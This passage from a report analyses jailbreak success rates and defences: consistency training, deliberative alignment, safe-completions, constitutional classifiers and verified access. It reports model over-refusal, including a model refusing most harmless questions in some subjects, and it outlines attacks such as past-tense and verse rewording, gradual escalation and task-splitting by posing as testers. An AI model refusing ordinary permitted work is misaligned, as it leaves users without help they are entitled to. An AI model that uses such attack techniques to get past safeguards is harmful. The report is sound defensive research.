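| Past tense on GPT-4o | 88% | 100 | Requests on which at least one of 20 rewordings succeeded |
| Verse on 25 models | 43% | 1,200 | Single replies |
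| Known jailbreaks on 39 open models | 40% | 1,200 | Single replies, averaged over all attacks |
| Chemical misuse on GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | Private | Breaks within one attempt |

The order of the rows is a very poor guide to which attack is strongest. Crescendo's rate was 56% per run, and the past-tense attack's was 57% for a single rewording, so most of the gap between those two and verse comes from how many attempts the researchers counted. Suppose attack A works 30% of the time and attack B works 10%. If one paper reports a single attempt with A and another reports the best of 10 independent attempts with B, B looks stronger, at 65% to A's 30%.

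The requests differ too. Including requests a model would answer anyway raises every attack's measured success rate, and the baseline in the test of known jailbreaks was already 20%. The judges also used different standards. The one used for verse could count a willing tone as harmful, while others checked for usable content. The models span more than two years, and a company can change a model or its filters without changing the name, so two tests of "GPT-4o" may not have tested the same system.

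Active filters can matter more than any of this. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the models attacked a simulated company network with their cyber safeguards disabled. The results show what the models can do, but the institute warns that these results don't reflect performance in public use. A jailbreak rate measured on a model without filters has the same limitation.

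Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Jailbreak Foundry* that changes in datasets, testing software and judging make results hard to compare. They turn published attacks into working code that can run under the same conditions. There are many attacks to convert, since one collection they cite contains 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024 alone.

Comparisons within one experiment are much more reliable. For the cost comparison in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI ran the same automatically generated attacks against four models. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For Grok 4.5, finding one that worked in every subject tested cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, finding a universal jailbreak cost less than $300. The researchers found none for Claude Fable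 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

The ranking is convincing because the requests, attacks and scoring were the same for all four. The dollar figures are less general, since they are based on a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools. The researchers also held some attacks back and found that expertise could increase the number of successful jailbreaks tenfold on some models.

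The UK institute broke GPT-5.6 in every round, while FAR.AI failed to break GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be correct because the tests differed. The institute's experts attacked versions from before the launch, and OpenAI blocked the attacks they reported. FAR.AI then tested the released model with an automated toolkit that couldn't adapt the way an expert can. A buyer who saw only one of these results would get the wrong idea of how safe the model was.

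## What reduces the effect, and at what cost?

Developers can train a model to respond differently to cues, or put filters around it. Either defence can let harmful requests through or block harmless ones. With subtle cues, it is hard to reduce one error without increasing the other, because honest users write the same sentences as attackers.

### Measuring over-refusal

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that a model refuses. XSTest, a common test described in *PsychoSafe* (2026), has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, such as "How do I kill the lights in the hall?" (an invented example), and 200 unsafe prompts built from the same templates. The unsafe prompts are needed because a model that answers everything has an over-refusal rate of zero. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biology research, also includes 15 prompts that a good model should refuse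 at least 95% of the time.

Test designers choose harmless requests that models are likely to refuse, so a filter that blocks 1 in 2,000 requests from the public could block a fifth of the safe prompts in XSTest.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%. These rates had almost no correlation with how often the models complied with harmful requests (−0.03), so a model that refuses more harmless requests isn't generally safer. But the paper compared finished models, some of which do better than others on both measures. When a developer adds one defence to one model, improving one measure usually worsens the other.

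Some over-refusal seems to come from the way developers write training examples. *Refuse without Refusal* found that models refused fewer harmless requests when the refusals in those examples gave only the reasons, without the usual stock opening sentence. Rotating 15 versions of that sentence also helped, but less.

### Training on reworded requests

The most direct defence against a cue is to add examples of it to safety training, paired with refusals. This worked against past-tense questions in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, but their model also refused harmless requests more often.

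Such examples cover only the cues the developer thought of. Bisconti and colleagues tested verse and concluded that current safety training doesn't carry over to new styles, so an attacker can look for a style the examples leave out.

Narrow training can weaken refusals on other prompts. A version of Qwen3.5 27B fine-tuned in *PsychoSafe* complied with almost no harmful requests on one benchmark, but it refused only 17% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, compared with 59% for the original model. It probably treated those prompts as outside the subject of its training.

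A good result on a fixed set of attacks is also weak evidence that a defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to 12 recent defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

### Teaching a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training uses a model's own behaviour as the example to follow. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested it at Google DeepMind. They gave a model a plain prompt, recorded its reply, and trained it to give the same reply when the prompt also contained a cue. For one pair of prompts, training tries to reduce

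L = −log P(y | x_cue)

where x_cue is the prompt with the cue and y is the model's original reply to the plain prompt. L is small when that reply is likely despite the cue.

Suppose the bookshop chatbot can only reveal an ending or refuse to. It refuses the plain question, but when the user mentions a reading group, the chance of a refusal is 55%, so L is −ln(0.55), or about 0.60. If training raises that chance to 95%, L falls to about 0.05.

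The developer doesn't have to write new answers, and if the model's policy changes, its replies to plain prompts supply updated examples. However, the method also copies bad replies. In the first section's example, the chatbot revealed the ending in 20% of conversations with the plain question, and those replies would become examples too. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by keeping only harmful requests that the model refused when plain but answered when combined with a jailbreak. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a study in which consistency training made existing misalignment worse.

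The researchers also tried activation consistency training, which makes the model's activations, rather than its replies, resemble those for the plain prompt. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. ClearHarm and WildguardTest contain harmful requests, while the requests used from XSTest and WildJailbreak look harmful but are harmless.

| Training | ClearHarm: attack success | WildguardTest: attack success | XSTest: answered | WildJailbreak: answered |
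|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Consistent replies | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Consistent activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Refusals written by an older model | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Training for consistent replies almost eliminated successful attacks on ClearHarm, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, which are written in the style of jailbreaks. A model that had learned to ignore the style would have kept answering them, so this one had probably learned, at least in part, to treat the style as a sign of danger. Every jailbreak in its training was paired with a refusal, which may explain this. Adding harmless requests in the same style, paired with helpful answers, should correct the problem, and Irpan and colleagues expect that a suitable mix would. They also say that milder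 settings reduce helpfulness less, with smaller gains in safety.

Ordinary training on an older model's refusals worked nearly as well against attacks as consistency training, and the model still answered more of the harmless prompts. Consistency training's advantage against jailbreaks is therefore less clear than the ClearHarm result suggests. The two harmless sets are also small, with 86 and 105 prompts.

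Most of these jailbreaks were conspicuous, so the researchers' sycophancy tests, in which a user says they like a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, are a closer test of subtle cues. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, avoided the user's answer on 62% of questions before it was trained to reply consistently and 74% after. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 86% to 89%, but its accuracy on questions without the user's hint fell by about one percentage point.

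Developers have to decide which cues are irrelevant before they can use this method, because it trains a model to ignore them. A model can safely ignore a user's opinion about the answer to two plus two, since the opinion doesn't change the answer. But a user's stated purpose or state of mind often does matter, as in the self-harm tests, and training a model to ignore it would make the model more dangerous.

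### Reasoning about a written policy

Most safety training shows a model examples and leaves it to infer the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series reasoning models the rules themselves:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety examples.
2. Put the relevant safety policy in the system prompt and have a model write out its reasoning and answer.
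3. Keep the good examples, remove the policy from the prompt, and fine-tune the model on them, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided.
4. Train the model further with rewards from another model that can read the policy.

In principle, a model that works out what a request would produce and checks that against a rule should depend less on alarming words and so handle subtle cues well. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o and answered more of the harmless prompts in XSTest. But past-tense questions still got past an early version of o1, and persuasion cues raised compliance on newer reasoning models.

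Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that reasoning often makes little difference to the outcome. In four open-weight models, a probe trained on each model's activation at the first token of its reasoning predicted whether the model would refuse in the end with 76% to 88% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For 70% to 97% of prompts, the usual outcome was the same with reasoning on or off. Turning reasoning on did not make any model better on both harmful and harmless requests.

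The researchers then tested nine defences meant to encourage reasoning about safety. Three insert reminders while the model reasons, and six train it further. The table gives one result for each model.

| Model and defence | Harmful requests answered: before | After | Harmless requests refused: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe (training) | 86.9% | 30.9% | 6.0% | 44.6% |
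| Olmo-3-7B-Think, RAPO (training) | 70.6% | 17.7% | 21.2% | 49.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, SafePath (reminder) | 47.3% | 31.9% | 38.5% | 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, STAR-1 (training) | 26.5% | 71.7% | 44.9% | 14.8% |

None of the 36 combinations of model and defence lowered both rates. Most made the model more cautious in general, but some, such as STAR-1 on GPT-OSS-20B, made it less cautious. The results show that text that looks like careful deliberation may have little to do with the model's decision. They don't refute OpenAI's findings on o1, because these models are fairly small and Ri and colleagues deliberately chose difficult harmful prompts.

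### Judging the answer instead of the purpose

A model that bases its decision on the user's apparent intent is easy to mislead about that intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to focus on the safety of its answer. During training, each answer earns a reward

r = h × s

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1.

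In the bookshop, a reply that names the murderer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A discussion of the novel's themes that gives nothing away might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The chatbot does best by giving as much help as the policy allows, and a claim about an essay doesn't make it safe to name the murderer. (If a user openly states a wish to cause harm, OpenAI's policy still calls for a refusal.)

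GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests that could be innocent or harmful and by 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On biology prompts, 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. Because the two models differ in much more than their safety training, Yuan and colleagues also trained a pair that differed only in the safety method. Human reviewers rated 90% of answers from the model trained with the new method safe, compared with 87% from the model trained with the old one. They found the first model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the second in 30%.

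This experiment suggests that the method mainly reduces over-refusal while keeping safety about the same. The method offers little protection when an attacker splits a harmful project into parts, as the spies who used Claude Code did, because each answer can be safe by itself.

### Safety classifiers

Subtle wording gets past an output classifier less easily, because a useful answer has to contain the dangerous information however the user words the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built the first version of Anthropic's classifiers, which screened prompts and answers separately for content about weapons. To make the classifiers less sensitive to wording, they translated and paraphrased the training examples and added known jailbreak techniques.

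The classifiers raised the share of jailbreak attempts that a version of Claude refused from 14% to more than 95%, measured on attempts the researchers had kept out of training. They also raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier, much stricter prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak.

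Filters that screen prompts and answers separately can miss harm that appears only when the two are read together. In the bookshop, a user might ask, "So it's the one who is left?" and the chatbot might reply, "Yes," which contains nothing to block when screened on its own.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the conversation along with the answer as the model writes it. This took 50% more compute, so the final system first screens traffic with a probe that reads activations the model already produces, and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier. The probe can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a closer check rather than a refusal.

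The table compares the systems. A high-risk attack is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Computing cost, relative to the first | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
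| Probe, then a classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and convincing, but the evidence for greater safety is weaker than the ranking suggests. If testers found high-risk attacks on the newest system at the same rate as on the oldest, they would expect about four in 198,000 attempts, but would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their own rebuilt version of the older system had a rate of only 0.073%. The final system refuses slightly more often than the two intermediate ones.

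No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Avoiding the filters can make an answer worse. Two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

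These results cover one narrow and heavily defended subject. A company would need clear rules about what counts as a bad answer before it could catch biased answers to ordinary questions.

### Looking beyond one message

Gradual escalation works because each message looks harmless, so a defence needs to assess the whole conversation. The exchange classifier does this from outside the model. Training can also change how the model responds. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation than previous models did.

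Even a filter that reads a whole conversation can miss a plan spread over several. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company improved the ability of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards to use context from more than one conversation. The company also treats accounts it considers higher-risk more strictly. Such measures address attempts to give separate tasks to separate instances. But they require the company to connect more of what each user writes, and an honest security tester's activity may look suspicious for the same reasons as an attacker's.

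### The classifier added to Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 returned from its suspension with a classifier against the "fix this code" technique from Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but does not say how many more harmless coding requests it flags.

An invented example shows why that figure matters. Suppose a million coding requests include 100 from people who use the technique to cause harm. The classifier stops 99 of them, along with 1% of the harmless requests, which is about 10,000, or 101 for every harmful one it stops. If a harmless answer does one unit of good and a harmful answer does H units of harm, as in the earlier example, the classifier is worth having only if H is above 101.

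Blocking a request loses less value than this suggests, because Anthropic passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. If the older model's answer is worth 0.8 units, each block of a harmless request loses only 0.2, and the limit for H falls to about 20. But the fallback also reduces the benefit of blocking. Opus 4.8 can find the flaws in Amazon's report too, so the classifier prevents very little there unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request. The classifier makes more sense as protection against variations of the technique that might reach flaws only Fable 5 can find, although the 99% applies to the reported technique and not necessarily to variations.

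The safeguards already affected some users more than others. At launch, Anthropic said they would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long technical projects, and flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals of nearly 100% on questions in those two subjects. The average over all sessions can still be low because most people never ask about either subject.

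The model very rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, according to Anthropic's system card (the safety report published with a model), so it was not the main cause. The filters in front of it were deliberately strict, and a company can adjust a filter without retraining the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later update that made the biology classifier trigger on many fewer harmless requests.

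### Replacing claims with checks

A biologist or security tester whose work resembles an attack can't prove who they are by describing their job in a prompt. With verified access, the company confirms the user's identity outside the conversation and then gives them a model with fewer restrictions.

Anthropic blocks high-risk security work on Fable 5, including authorised penetration tests, "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". It reserves the less restricted Mythos models for selected organisations. By September 2026, these organisations included vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

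Verification addresses false claims of purpose, which work because they take no effort to make. The spies who posed as security testers would have needed real or stolen credentials. Verification also makes strict filters for everyone else easier to justify, since the people with the strongest need have another way to get help.

A credential check disadvantages honest people who can't pass it. In the earlier example, 80% of honest users did not pass, probably including students, hobbyists and independent researchers. Someone with harmful aims can also get hold of a verified account, and the less restricted model behind it may be easy to mislead. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the two models' system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes Mythos 5.1's willingness to accept unverifiable claims of authorisation as a relative weakness.

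### What recent system cards report

OpenAI and Anthropic report different patterns for their recent models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also says in its safety overview that the improvement extends to longer tasks and that the model can be stricter with users flagged as high-risk. This large gain comes from training the model itself, before any filter acts. The model still didn't refuse about 1 request in 12, so filters and limits on repeated attempts remain important.

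Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable answers to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In longer conversations, it did about as well as Mythos 5. The safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service improved its answers, so a business using the model without them may get worse results. Anthropic had found no critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the version with stronger safeguards.

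These results don't isolate the effect of subtle cues. A developer can improve its overall score by blocking well-known jailbreaks without reducing the effect of a polite explanation. Measuring that effect would require matched controls, which neither company's headline figures include.

### Models that run without a provider's filters

The companies behind Claude and ChatGPT run their models on computers they control, so every request passes through their filters. But anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy of an open-weight model and leave out the safety classifier. Even a probe that reads the model's activations works only if the operator runs it and acts on its warnings. The developer also can't monitor accounts, check credentials or limit attempts on someone else's computer.

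When users run an open-weight model themselves, its only protection is its training, which they can undo by retraining it. They can also control how its replies begin, which is the method that got past Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals. A company that offers an open-weight model as a service can add filters, but an attacker can avoid them by downloading the model and doesn't need subtle wording to do so.
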